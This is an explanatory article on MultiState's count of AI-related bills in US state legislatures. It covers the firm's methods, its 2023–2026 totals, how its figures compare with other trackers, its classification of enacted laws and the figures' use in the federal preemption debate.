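# MultiState's tracker of artificial intelligence bills in US state legislatures

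## Who runs the tracker and how it counts bills

MultiState is an American government-affairs firm that helps companies and trade associations follow and try to influence state and local governments. Since 2023 it has also run multistate.ai, a website about state policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The site is best known for its running count of AI-related bills introduced in the 50 state legislatures. The count was 635 for 2024, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the tracker's main page, and had reached 1,561 for 2026 by March of that year. Both supporters and opponents of having Congress override state AI laws cite such totals. The meaning of the totals depends a good deal on what MultiState counts as an AI bill, which has much to do with the firm's business.

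### The firm and its clients

The company history in MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates* begins in 1984 with Paul Hallman, general counsel of a trade association in Washington, and Steve Markowitz, who ran government relations for a corporation in New York. Neither could be expected to know whom to hire in a state capital such as Austin, Texas, so they built a network of vetted state and local lobbyists that clients could reach through one firm. MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates* still lists finding lobbyists among the company's services, along with lobbying compliance, advocacy campaigns, coalition management, bill tracking, and a service headed "Influence Tech Policy".

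Public Policy Holding Company (PPHC), which owns several lobbying and communications businesses, has owned MultiState since 2023. It announced the purchase on 1 March of that year for an initial $22 million (PPHC, *Presentation via Investor Meet Company*, 2023). PPHC's shares trade in New York and London. In a press release, PPHC (2026) described MultiState as a business that helps "companies and trade associations" with policy across the states.

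MultiState's clients include organisations with a stake in the bills it counts. The firm's home page carries a testimonial from the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, and the count includes bills on autonomous vehicles. Twitter, now X, registered as an employer of lobbyists through the firm in Washington State, according to an undated entry in the state's lobbying register, the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Twitter (thru MultiState Associates LLC)*. Nearly half of the AI-related laws states enacted in 2025 deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), and MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) notes that a few of these laws place duties on websites that host them.

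MultiState also uses the count as advertising. Its sales page, *Track Artificial Intelligence legislation in real time*, opens with the hundreds of AI bills before the legislatures and then offers help finding the ones that matter. This is not evidence that the figures are wrong, and MultiState publishes cautions about them. But the count grew out of a commercial service for people who want to know which bills might affect them, and it still reflects that purpose.

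MultiState is separate from the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan coalition of state lawmakers. The group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states by October 2024, when the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, formally announced it, according to Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2024). The announcement came with a website for following that year's AI bills, which makes it easier to confuse the two. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the group's members said they planned to release draft model bills for the 2025 sessions.

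### The website and the newsletter

The newsletter's first issue, MultiState's *States Go to School on Artificial Intelligence*, is undated. It mentions a Connecticut working group that would meet on 12 October and had to report by February 2024, so MultiState must have sent it in late September or early October 2023. There was little law to write about then. Eight states had created a dedicated group to study AI, and another 11 had assigned the job to a standing committee or a state agency. The second issue was titled "How to Define AI?", a question MultiState has had to answer for its tracker ever since.

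Bill Kramer, a lawyer and vice president of the firm, launched the site. According to the staff profile in MultiState's *State Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025*, he oversees the firm's research services and had earlier set up similar trackers for COVID-19 policy and reproductive health care. He also advises clients and manages coalitions, and was once deputy executive director of the association of state chambers of commerce. Max Rieper, the firm's counsel for technology and privacy policy, is the other main figure. His work "undergirds" the site, according to MultiState's *Technology & Privacy*. Rieper used to evaluate government programmes for the Kansas Legislature and now gives presentations to industry groups and MultiState clients. Most of the picture files attached to issues from 2024 and 2025 have the names Bill, Max and Kim, which suggests that a third colleague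 shares the writing.

A typical issue of MultiState's *Weekly Updates* has an essay on one trend and short reports on what particular states have done. In 2026 the newsletter came out about once a week from early February to mid-May, when most legislatures meet, and closer to once a fortnight after that. Volume 117 went out on 20 November. Subjects that year included companion chatbots, AI in schools, driverless cars and ballot measures against data centres.

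Much of this is free. Anyone can look at the yearly totals, a map with the bills of each state, a policy overview for each of the 50 states and a public edition of the newsletter. MultiState also sells a premium subscription, "ai+", which adds

- regular email updates;
- full access to the trend pages, each of which covers one subject (health care, say, or algorithmic discrimination) with analysis, maps and a selected list of bills;
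- briefings on the laws of each state and a dashboard for comparing states;
- longer research projects, and quarterly webinars at which subscribers can question the staff.

The site keeps separate archives for the public and for subscribers, though many issues of the newsletter turn up in both.

### How a state bill becomes law

A bill counts as introduced once a legislator has formally filed it, whatever happens to it afterwards. A committee usually considers it first and may amend it or let it die. The bill must then pass both chambers of the legislature (Nebraska has only one) before the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto, but most states require more than a simple majority.

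Colorado's SB 189, which rewrote the state's 2024 AI law, became law in 2026. The Senate approved it by 34 votes to 1 in early May, leaving the House until the session ended on 13 May to pass it. It takes effect in January 2027, and the state's attorney general had published draft regulations by August 2026. Most bills do not become law. California legislators considered 96 AI-related bills in 2026, and fewer than half passed both chambers. MultiState says that, on average, less than 15% of state bills on all subjects become law.

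Companion bills complicate any count of state legislation. In New York and several other states, lawmakers often file matching bills in both chambers to pass one law. New York's 2025 law against software that helps landlords coordinate rents, for example, began as A 1417 in the Assembly and S 7882 in the Senate. MultiState lists New York's companion bills separately when they are introduced but merges them in its list of enacted bills, so this law appears twice among the introductions and once among the enactments. MultiState says it does this for simplicity, but it makes proposals look less likely to become law than they are. Suppose legislators file 100 proposals as 200 companion bills and enact ten of the proposals. The success rate is 10%, but the two lists would give 5%.

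Carry-over bills also complicate the count. Most states organise their work in two-year sessions, and many let bills left unfinished in the first year continue into the second. A bill filed in February 2025 can then become law in 2026 without anyone filing it again, so anyone counting 2026 bills has to decide whether to include it. States also don't all start their sessions in the same year. Most are in a 2025–2026 session, but New Jersey and Virginia ran theirs from 2024 to 2025. For this reason, MultiState's list of laws enacted in 2025 includes two Virginia bills that the governor signed in 2024.

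Congress can also override state laws on a subject, because federal law prevails under the US Constitution where the two conflict. This is called preemption. Congress may replace the state laws with a single national standard, or it may stop states from enforcing their laws and put nothing in their place. In 2025, House Republicans proposed something like the second option, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI. In its newsletter on the plan, MultiState recalled the long campaign by companies for a national data privacy law and described the standard they wanted as "more favorable to industry interests", although it has such companies as clients.

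### How a bill gets into the count

MultiState bases its count on the bill tracking it does for clients. The firm explains in the methodology note on its tracker page that it follows hundreds of thousands of bills for hundreds of clients, who each have different reasons to care about certain bills. A carmaker may want every bill on testing driverless cars, while a health insurer may want bills that limit software for reviewing claims. Staff tailor the tracking to each client.

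MultiState then screens the bills with a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The model is custom-trained and draws on the knowledge of the firm's policy specialists. Human analysts review and categorise the bills and summarise every version of each one.

How the model and the analysts divide the work is less clear. MultiState's *State Legislative and Regulatory Tracking* promises technology that "filters out what doesn't" matter, which suggests that the model discards some bills before an analyst sees them. Elsewhere the firm promises that analysts review every piece of legislation. Both statements can be true if "every" means every bill the model lets through, but then a bill the model missed would probably never be counted. Both statements come from sales pages for the client service, and the methodology note for the public count doesn't mention a language model.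 It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the public count relies on the same screening.

MultiState organises the AI bills internally into dozens of subtopics and merges these for the public total, which it calls "an amalgamation of many different perspectives". The note gives no rule for a bill that belongs under several subtopics, though a sensible count would enter it only once. The firm defines "AI-related" broadly, and the published definition includes

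- bills on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video;
- bills that form task forces and committees to study AI policy;
- "right to compute" bills, which protect the freedom to own and use computing resources, and bills on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI products under relaxed rules;
- budget items that encourage AI investment in a state or pay for education in the use of AI;
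- bills on other technologies that MultiState groups with AI, such as autonomous vehicles and facial recognition.

The 2025 laws included in the count vary widely. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to publish a framework for how they apply safety standards and best practices. They must also send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Mississippi's SB 2426 deals with a task force to study AI. Connecticut's SB 1377 allows the testing of autonomous vehicles, a subject states were legislating on well before ChatGPT. Each law adds one to the total, although a company covered by the California law would have to change its conduct and could ignore the Mississippi law. The headline count doesn't separate enacted laws by the duties they impose, but MultiState does this in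 a separate analysis.

The category includes subjects that the definition doesn't mention. The 2025 list of enacted laws includes limits on pricing algorithms and an Oregon law that bars anything other than a human from using certain nursing titles. In November 2026 MultiState reported that Texas lawmakers had filed more than 30 AI-related bills ahead of the 2027 session, and its summary of them mentions moratoriums on data centres. The definition gives examples but sets no outer limit, so the firm's analysts decide which bills count and can change what they count as new subjects come up.

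Outsiders can only partly tell where that boundary is, because MultiState doesn't publish its full list of subtopics, its search terms, or an estimate of how many bills it wrongly includes or misses. Its site index lists newsletters, state overviews and trend pages, but no page with this information. The trend pages offer some clues to the subtopics, with separate pages for election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes, employment, facial recognition and half a dozen other subjects.

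CAID, a group at the University of Denver with its own tracker, is more open about its method than MultiState. It documents its keyword patterns, its rules for sorting bills into two tiers, and how it reconciled its data with the National Conference of State Legislatures' list. Another researcher could rerun that procedure and dispute its choices. Readers of MultiState's map can check a state's listed bills for any that do not belong, but missing bills are much harder to find because nobody outside the firm knows what it searched for.

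## Bills introduced and enacted from 2023 to 2026, and how other counts differ

MultiState counted fewer than 200 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in 2023 and 1,561 in the first months of 2026. The number of laws enacted has grown more slowly. The table's 2025 totals come from MultiState's year-end newsletter, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the rest come from its tracker page. The last column gives the share of bills that became law, where the number of laws is available.

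| Year | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 200 | not given | – |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| 2026, to March | 1,561 | not given | – |

The 2024 bills came from 45 states, the 2025 bills from all 50, and the 2026 bills from 45. Congress debated another 107 AI bills in 2024, which MultiState does not count in its state total.

MultiState put the 2023 total at 150 bills, mostly bills to study AI, according to a summary of its May 2024 newsletter *AI Legislation, By The Numbers* in the firm's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills*. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, counted 191 for the same year.

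### How the totals change within a year

Around the start of 2024, MultiState was tracking 170 AI bills in 18 states, according to Max Rieper in Pluribus News' *Hundreds of AI bills introduced in states*. By May the count had passed 600. Around the middle of the year it was nearly 650, with 55 enacted, according to Pluribus News' *6 major AI bills passed in ‘24* (2024). The final total was 635, so MultiState apparently removed some bills. The number of laws rose from 55 to 99 because governors sign many bills late in the year. California's governor signed 18 AI bills in September 2024 alone.

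In early March 2025, TechCrunch's *US lawmakers have already introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025* (2025) cited 781 pending bills from MultiState's tracker and compared them with 743 for all of 2024. The 743 is one more than the sum of MultiState's 635 state bills and the 107 in Congress. The 781 therefore probably includes federal bills too, and doesn't belong in the same series as the 1,208.

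On 21 November 2025, MultiState reported 1,136 bills and 136 laws. In its year-end newsletter a few weeks later, it reported 1,208 bills and 144 laws. The number of laws rose because governors were still signing bills, and New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable models, was awaiting a decision in November. MultiState gives no reason for the 72 additional bills. Only seven states were still in session on 21 November, so its analysts may have added bills that legislators had filed earlier in the year.

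The November report also incorrectly gives 136 laws as 10% of 1,136 bills. The correct figure is 12%, which is also the enactment rate under the revised year-end totals.

MultiState also counts "major actions" on AI policy, which include regulations and executive orders as well as laws. This total, which is easy to confuse with the counts above, covers several years and had reached 271 by the end of 2025. California accounted for 38 of the actions and Texas, in second place, for 16.

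### Why the years are hard to compare

The share of bills that became law fell from 15.6% in 2024 to 11.9% in 2025. The legislative calendar may explain much of the drop, though legislators may also have become more reluctant to pass AI bills. In most states, 2024 was the second year of a two-year session and 2025 was the first year of the next. A bill that stalls in the first year of a session lowers that year's rate, even if it carries over and passes in the second.

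Bills introduced in one year and enacted in the next can make enactment rates look too low for the first year and too high for the second. For example, *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, lists Vermont's S 23 among the 2025 bills. The bill, on labelling AI videos of political candidates, became law in 2026, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

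The states in session also change from year to year. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they could add nothing to the 2024 total. This makes the growth from 635 bills in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025 look larger than it would in a fixed group of states, and any growth from 2025 to 2026 look smaller. Their 2025 sessions probably also raised the number of laws enacted that year. *Debunking The Deregulators*, an article by Winters and Weiland (2025) for the Consumer Federation of America, lists Texas, North Dakota and Montana among the states with the most AI laws in 2025.

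MultiState's double counting of New York's companion bills lowers the enactment rate in every year. It can explain a fall from one year to the next only if companion bills made up a larger share of the total in the second year. MultiState doesn't publish the number of companion bills, but they are unlikely to account for the whole fall from 2024 to 2025. Roughly 280 of the 1,208 bills in 2025 would have to be duplicates to bring that year's rate up to the 2024 rate of 15.6%, even if there had been no duplicates in 2024.

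Both rates are fairly close to MultiState's average for state bills on all subjects, so AI bills seem about as likely to become law as other bills.

### Other counts of the 2024 and 2025 sessions

For 2024 the broad counts mostly agree. BSA had counted 693 bills and 113 laws by 22 October, an enactment rate of 16.3%. *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a total of more than 100 AI laws for the year. MultiState's 99 is a little lower than both. BSA's count was already higher with more than two months of the year left, so BSA and MultiState must have included different laws.

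More counts exist for 2025, and they differ far more. The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab builds its database mainly from LegiScan, a service that collects state legislative records. Winters and Weiland, who used the database, describe it as including everything. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own association, also keeps a broad list, with categories including health care, elections and criminal uses of AI. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts enacted AI laws, with a separate total for data centre laws, as its director explains in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

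Some organisations count only the bills that matter most to companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers "industry-focused" bills, including some on government use of AI that affect companies indirectly, such as rules for buying AI systems from private vendors. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is narrower. It leaves out bills that apply only to government and bills limited to one industry, such as those on AI in health insurance. By October 2025 its directory of enacted laws had only seven entries, from California, Colorado, Utah and Texas.

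The Brookings Institution's *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) reports far fewer measures than MultiState does, although it counts those "related to AI", which sounds as broad as MultiState's category.

| Count for 2025 | As of | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | full year | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt, cited by Winters and Weiland | 11 August | 1,065 | 219 |
| NCSL, cited by Gluck and colleagues | October | 1,033 | – |
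| Brookings | 27 June | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, from Gluck and colleagues | September | 210 | 11 signed, 9 awaiting signature |
| IAPP, cited by Winters and Weiland | July | 56 | 6 |
| New York University, from Brennen | full year | – | 159 |

The largest gaps between counts come from different definitions of an AI law. Brookings counted 22 laws on 27 June 2025, and New York University counted 121 by 1 July, a difference too large to come from four days of new laws. Vanderbilt counted 219 by August, while MultiState counted 136 in November. Timing can't explain that gap, because the number of laws only grows during a year and the later count should be higher. Vanderbilt's database probably includes more laws that deal with AI only in passing.

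Even within one state, counts can differ widely depending on which bills are included. CAID, the University of Denver group, found 108 AI-related bills in Colorado between 2021 and early 2026, but AI was the main subject of only 38.

Counts also differ because people sort the same list in different ways. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), NCSL tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025. When Gluck and colleagues sorted NCSL's list by whether a bill would place obligations on industry, they found 295 that would, or 30.1%. Evidently, a bill can concern private companies without requiring anything of them. The percentage leaves out some bills, because the two parts of their chart add up to 980, not 1,033.

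Some of the smaller gaps arise because the counts were taken on different dates. NCSL had published its count of 1,033 bills by October, when MultiState's count was also still growing. MultiState's November count of 1,136 was 10% higher than NCSL's figure, and its year-end total was 17% higher.

Vanderbilt's August count was too early to include most of California's laws. The timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates the state's frontier safety law to 29 September 2025 and several other AI laws to 13 October. Including these laws would put Vanderbilt's total even further above MultiState's.

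In the Future of Privacy Forum's figures, Gluck and colleagues count a bill as enacted once both chambers have passed it, even if the governor hasn't signed it. They list 11 signed bills and nine unsigned ones. One of the nine, California's AB 1064, would have restricted children's access to chatbots, but the governor later vetoed it, as CCIA notes. The combined total of 20 is therefore higher than the number of bills that became law.

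Sources can also keep using an old count after the year has ended. In February 2026, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa wrote in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* that 38 states had enacted roughly 100 laws in 2025. New York University had found laws in 39 states by 1 July 2025 and in 46 by the end of the year, so the lower figures look like a count from summer 2025.

### The 2026 figure

MultiState's tracker page showed a total of 1,561 bills on 20 March 2026, according to a copy saved that day by the Longterm Wiki, a reference site. On the same day the Free State Foundation, citing NCSL's tracker, reported that lawmakers in 44 states and Washington, D.C. had introduced over 800 AI bills. MultiState's total was nearly twice NCSL's, although it had been only about a sixth larger the year before.

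Carry-over bills may be part of the reason. Of the 44 states in the second year of a two-year session, 23 let bills carry over from 2025, while in the other 21 sponsors had to refile unfinished bills. MultiState explains these rules beside the 2026 total but doesn't make clear whether the total includes carry-over bills. It says lawmakers "introduced" the 1,561 bills, which suggests that all are new. But the 170 bills it was tracking at the start of 2024 included some that were "carrying over from last year", so the firm has combined old and new bills before.

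The 1,561 probably includes at least some old bills, but they can't fully explain the difference. NCSL's list seems to include old bills too, since the Free State Foundation lists Vermont's S 23 among the laws for 2026. MultiState may also have started counting more subjects as AI-related, or NCSL may have been slower to add new bills.

Carried-over bills could account for much of the 2026 total of 1,561. Of the 1,208 bills from 2025, 144 became law, so up to 1,064 could in theory have carried over, leaving only about 500 new ones. The real number of new bills must be higher because many states don't allow carry-over, but the total still isn't proof that legislators filed more new AI bills in early 2026 than in all of 2025. Comparing 2026 with 2024, also the second year of a legislative session in most states, doesn't settle the question, because fewer than 200 bills from 2023 were available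 to carry over then.

MultiState doesn't seem to have replaced the March figure. The newsletter summaries in its *Weekly Updates*, which run to 20 November 2026, contain no later national total and no count of the laws enacted that year. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents startups, still used "more than 1,500" that summer, when most sessions were ending. On 1 December, CCIA (2026) announced its own report on the year and said nearly every state in session had introduced AI legislation, but the announcement gave no total.

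The best available count of 2026 laws therefore comes from Brennen at New York University, who found that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. They had also enacted 28 laws on data centres, compared with 27 a year earlier. The number of states with a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Texas and the other states whose legislatures skip even-numbered years could account for up to four of that drop of ten.

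By this count, states were passing slightly fewer AI laws in a year when MultiState counted far more bills. In March, MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) described state AI legislation as still "trending upward". By September, the firm was writing that state regulation had stalled early in the year. The two statements are compatible if the first is mainly about bills introduced and the second about laws passed.

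The mid-year gap of 12 laws may not have lasted. In 2025, states enacted another 38 AI laws after 1 July. On 1 July 2026, ten of the states without a new AI law were still in session. One was California, whose governor signed several AI bills by the end of September. The 2026 total also depends on New York, where legislators passed a group of AI bills in June and the governor has until the end of December to sign them.

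## What the enacted laws require, by MultiState's classification

Most of the AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025 require nothing of the companies that build or use AI, according to MultiState. In November of that year, it sorted the 136 laws enacted by then according to what they require and of whom, and found that 26 impose specific duties on private companies. This figure is more informative than the headline totals, but it is approximate because several of the laws don't fit the group MultiState put them in.

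### How the sorting works

MultiState first asks whether a law places a mandate on private developers or deployers of AI. It considers such laws the most consequential for "regulated entities and their government affairs teams", the kind of clients it serves. It then classifies each mandate as broad or narrow. A narrow mandate applies only to a particular profession or part of the economy, such as nursing or health insurance. MultiState doesn't define a broad mandate, but presumably means one without such a limit.

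A developer is an organisation that builds AI systems, and a deployer is one that uses them in its business. If a software company builds a system that scores loan applications and a bank uses it, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer.

State laws can define developers differently. Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 205, also counts anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer, according to MultiState's *States Grapple with Defining AI “Developers”*. A bank that heavily retrained the loan system could therefore be both a developer and a deployer. California and New York use thresholds for computing power and revenue to separate large developers of frontier models from small ones, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

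Some companies are neither developers nor deployers in the usual sense. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* describes an early version of a Virginia bill that would have regulated "integrators", such as a company that builds someone else's résumé-scoring model into its own hiring software. An early Texas bill would have added "distributors", who sell AI systems. Neither term had appeared in an enacted law by late 2025, but some of that year's laws apply to companies that fall between developers and deployers, such as websites that host AI systems.

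### Results for 2025

MultiState updated its November figures at the end of the year.

| Type of law | November | Year-end |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 | 67 |
| Places mandates only on the public sector | 19 | 22 |
| Contains no mandate | 26 | 27 |
| Places a mandate on private developers or deployers | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 136 | 144 |

The deepfake laws mostly ban or criminalise particular uses of AI, or let victims sue. Among the public-sector mandates, California's SB 524 requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write all or part of a report. The laws without mandates include ones that set up study groups or allow companies to test driverless cars.

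In November, MultiState divided the 26 private-sector laws as follows:

| | Broad | Narrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Deployers | 1 | 15 | 16 |

Of the 15 narrow deployer laws, five concern health care, three concern chatbots, two concern sexual deepfakes and two concern pricing algorithms. Schools, public utilities and food delivery have one each. California enacted eight of the 26 private-sector laws, Texas enacted four, and 11 other states enacted the rest. By this count, 37 states added no private-sector mandate in 2025.

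*An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), the MultiState newsletter that announced these results, contains two mistakes that could mislead anyone quoting it. It gives the 110 laws without private-sector mandates as 69% of the total, but the correct figure is 81%. It also describes all 26 other laws as containing "broad" mandates, although MultiState had put only five of them in that category.

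The MultiState update doesn't divide the 28 laws into broad and narrow ones. One of the two additions must be New York's RAISE Act, which would presumably be a fifth broad developer law, but MultiState doesn't identify the other addition. Its tracker page now gives a total of 145 laws for 2025, one more than it has classified.

Other researchers also found that states preferred narrow laws. Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, reviewed 345 technology laws from 48 states and concluded that legislators had avoided comprehensive laws. The Future of Privacy Forum, whose list of AI bills is much shorter, found that most of the enacted bills on it dealt with government use of AI or state investment and put no direct obligations on industry.

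Sources disagree more on how many laws affect companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers. MultiState counts 28 for 2025 alone. The Forum includes some narrow laws, such as Maine's chatbot law, but it must leave out many that MultiState counts.

### One law from each group

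MultiState classifies California's SB 53, the law on safety frameworks for frontier models, as a broad developer law. It regulates the company that builds the model, whatever customers use it for, but few companies are large enough to be affected. When MultiState described the bill in the summer of 2025, it covered developers using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Broad" therefore refers to the range of uses a law covers and has little to do with how many companies must comply.

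California's SB 243 is a narrow developer law about companion chatbots, which companies design to form emotional relationships with users. An operator must

- make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm;
- tell users who are minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them every three hours to take a break;
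- take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual content for minors.

The law covers only one kind of product and exempts customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. The operator of a companion chatbot may have built the underlying model or may be paying to use someone else's. MultiState says that laws in this group typically bind deployers as well as developers, so the table above understates how many laws affect deployers.

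Utah's SB 332 is the only broad deployer law. It postpones the expiry of the state's 2024 AI Policy Act to July 2027. Under that act, certain licensed professionals, such as mental health providers, must tell consumers when they are interacting with AI. Others, such as telemarketers, must do so only when asked. The act covers many occupations, which is probably why MultiState classifies SB 332 as broad. Because SB 332 extended existing duties, counting it as a 2025 mandate makes that year look slightly more active than it was.

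The group is so small because more ambitious bills failed. Legislators introduced about a dozen broad deployer bills in 2025, including several modelled on Colorado's SB 205, which regulates businesses that use AI in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado delayed SB 205 until June 2026.

Nebraska's LB 77 is a narrow deployer law: it binds businesses that use AI, in a single industry. It covers utilization review, in which an insurer or its agent checks whether treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay. The agent may not use an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. MultiState put laws enacted in Texas and Maryland on the same subject in the same group, but the three laws are not equally strict. The Texas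 law (SB 815) bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision at all, while the Maryland law (HB 820) adds performance reviews and audits.

### Problems with the categories

The figure of 65 deepfake laws looks doubtful because it is exactly what remains when the other three categories are subtracted from the 136 laws. That leaves no laws on other misuses of AI, such as fraud, even though MultiState calls deepfake laws only the most popular kind in a wider class of laws that restrict what people may do with AI. The year-end figures have the same problem.

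MultiState's example of a different conduct rule is Utah's AI Policy Act, which makes clear that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. But MultiState lists SB 332, which extended that act, among the private-sector mandates. Perhaps MultiState labelled all the leftover laws as deepfake laws. Or the 65 may include the two deepfake laws that it also lists as mandates, which would leave room for two conduct rules on other subjects.

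The line between punishing misuse and regulating companies is also unclear in those two laws. California's AB 621 makes services liable for knowingly or recklessly helping to keep deepfake pornography available. Texas's HB 581 requires websites that offer tools for making artificial sexual material to verify users' ages. Another Texas law, SB 441, requires AI apps and websites to remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request. SB 441 plainly places a duty on companies, but it is not on MultiState's list of 26 laws. MultiState acknowledges that a small share of the deepfake laws place mandates on websites, so its figure of 110 laws without private-sector mandates is probably a little too high.

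MultiState seems to have made the opposite mistake with New Hampshire's HB 143, which it lists as a mandate on deployers. The law makes operators of AI chat services liable if they knowingly direct communications to a child that encourage self-harm, drug use or other specified conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) adds that people harmed can sue. These provisions fit MultiState's description of conduct rules, which punish a particular use of AI and let victims sue.

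MultiState lists Texas's HB 149, known as TRAIGA, among the broad developer laws, but by its own description the law belongs with the broad deployer laws. MultiState writes that legislators removed many of the private-sector duties from the bill and left some broad transparency mandates for deployers. Moving it would bring the totals to nine developer laws and 17 deployer laws, and Utah would no longer have the only broad deployer law.

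Two other laws in the broad developer group are also doubtful examples of mandates on developers, which leaves SB 53 as the only clear example among the four. California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This may make companies more careful, but it doesn't require them to do anything in particular, and it applies to those who used the AI as well as those who built it. From 2027, California's AB 853 bars platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering systems that fail to put the required hidden labels in AI-generated content, but a platform need not have developed the systems it hosts.

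New Mexico's HB 178 instructs the state's board of nursing to write standards for the use of AI. It doesn't directly bind companies, so any duties for private parties will come from the board's rules.

The count can also miss duties, because MultiState counts laws and one law may contain several duties. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* describes a New York requirement that businesses display a notice when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. None of the 26 summaries mentions this requirement, probably because New York put it in the same budget bill, A 3008, as its rules for companion chatbots, and MultiState summarised only the chatbot rules.

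As in the headline count, every law also has equal weight, so SB 53 adds as much to the total as Oregon's law on nursing titles. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) instead records duties separately, with a column for each of 12 kinds of obligation, including assessments, incident reports and rights of appeal. It marks three for SB 53 and eight for Colorado's SB 205. This shows that Colorado's law contains more kinds of duty, though not how burdensome each one is. MultiState's approach has the advantage of covering many more laws.

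### Laws enacted in 2026

MultiState doesn't appear to have published a similar breakdown of the 2026 laws, but its *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (January 2026) sorts chatbot laws into three types by subject.

| Type of chatbot law | Typical requirements | States named in January |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users they are interacting with AI | California, Colorado, Maine, Utah |
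| Companion chatbots | Give notice, respond to signs of self-harm, protect minors | California, New York |
| Professional services | Keep AI from providing therapy independently, with limited exceptions | Illinois, Nevada, Utah |

MultiState mapped all three, using therapy chatbots to represent the professional services. The maps show which states have acted, and a state can appear on more than one, so adding up the states on each map would not give the number of laws.

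By the start of May, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had joined California and New York in enacting companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). By late June, MultiState counted 12 states with such laws. Their requirements differ. For example, New York and Washington require reminders every three hours during long conversations, but many of the others do not.

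MultiState also classifies laws on political deepfakes, which 31 states had enacted by July 2026. Some states require a disclaimer on AI-generated content, while others ban deceptive deepfakes, usually in the 90 days before an election. Federal courts have blocked such laws in California and Hawaii, so not every state with a law can enforce it.

Several of the new laws would be hard to place in the 2025 categories. MultiState had predicted that deepfake bills would increasingly target AI platforms, payment processors and hosting services as well as the people who make the fakes. In June 2026 it reported that Minnesota had become the first state to ban online services from providing "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The law addresses deepfakes, but it also sets a strict rule for companies, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation.

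Connecticut's new AI act sets requirements for several uses of AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act might contain several narrow mandates and still count as one law.

Colorado's rewrite of SB 205 would also count as a private-sector mandate, because deployers must still tell consumers about certain automated decisions. It would therefore raise the 2026 total under MultiState's method, even though it reduces what companies have to do. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws and shows that the new one drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

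## How bill counts are used in the fight over federal preemption

Supporters of preemption usually cite the number of AI bills that state legislators have introduced. Opponents prefer the much smaller number that became law, or the even smaller number that bind companies. Both sides have used MultiState's figures, but many people who quote "1,000 bills" or "1,200 bills" don't say whose count they are using. MultiState has warned against treating its total as a reason for preemption.

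### The argument from 1,000 bills

*1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) argued for preemption on 9 May 2025. Kevin Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas at Austin's law school, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They wrote that there had already been 1,000 AI bills in just over four months of 2025, or almost eight a day.

Frazier and Thierer don't name a tracker in the text as the source of their figure of 1,000 bills. They describe only the "vast majority" of these as state bills, so their figure includes some bills in Congress. MultiState was following a similar number later that month, 1,009 state bills, according to its *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025), but that total leaves out bills in Congress.

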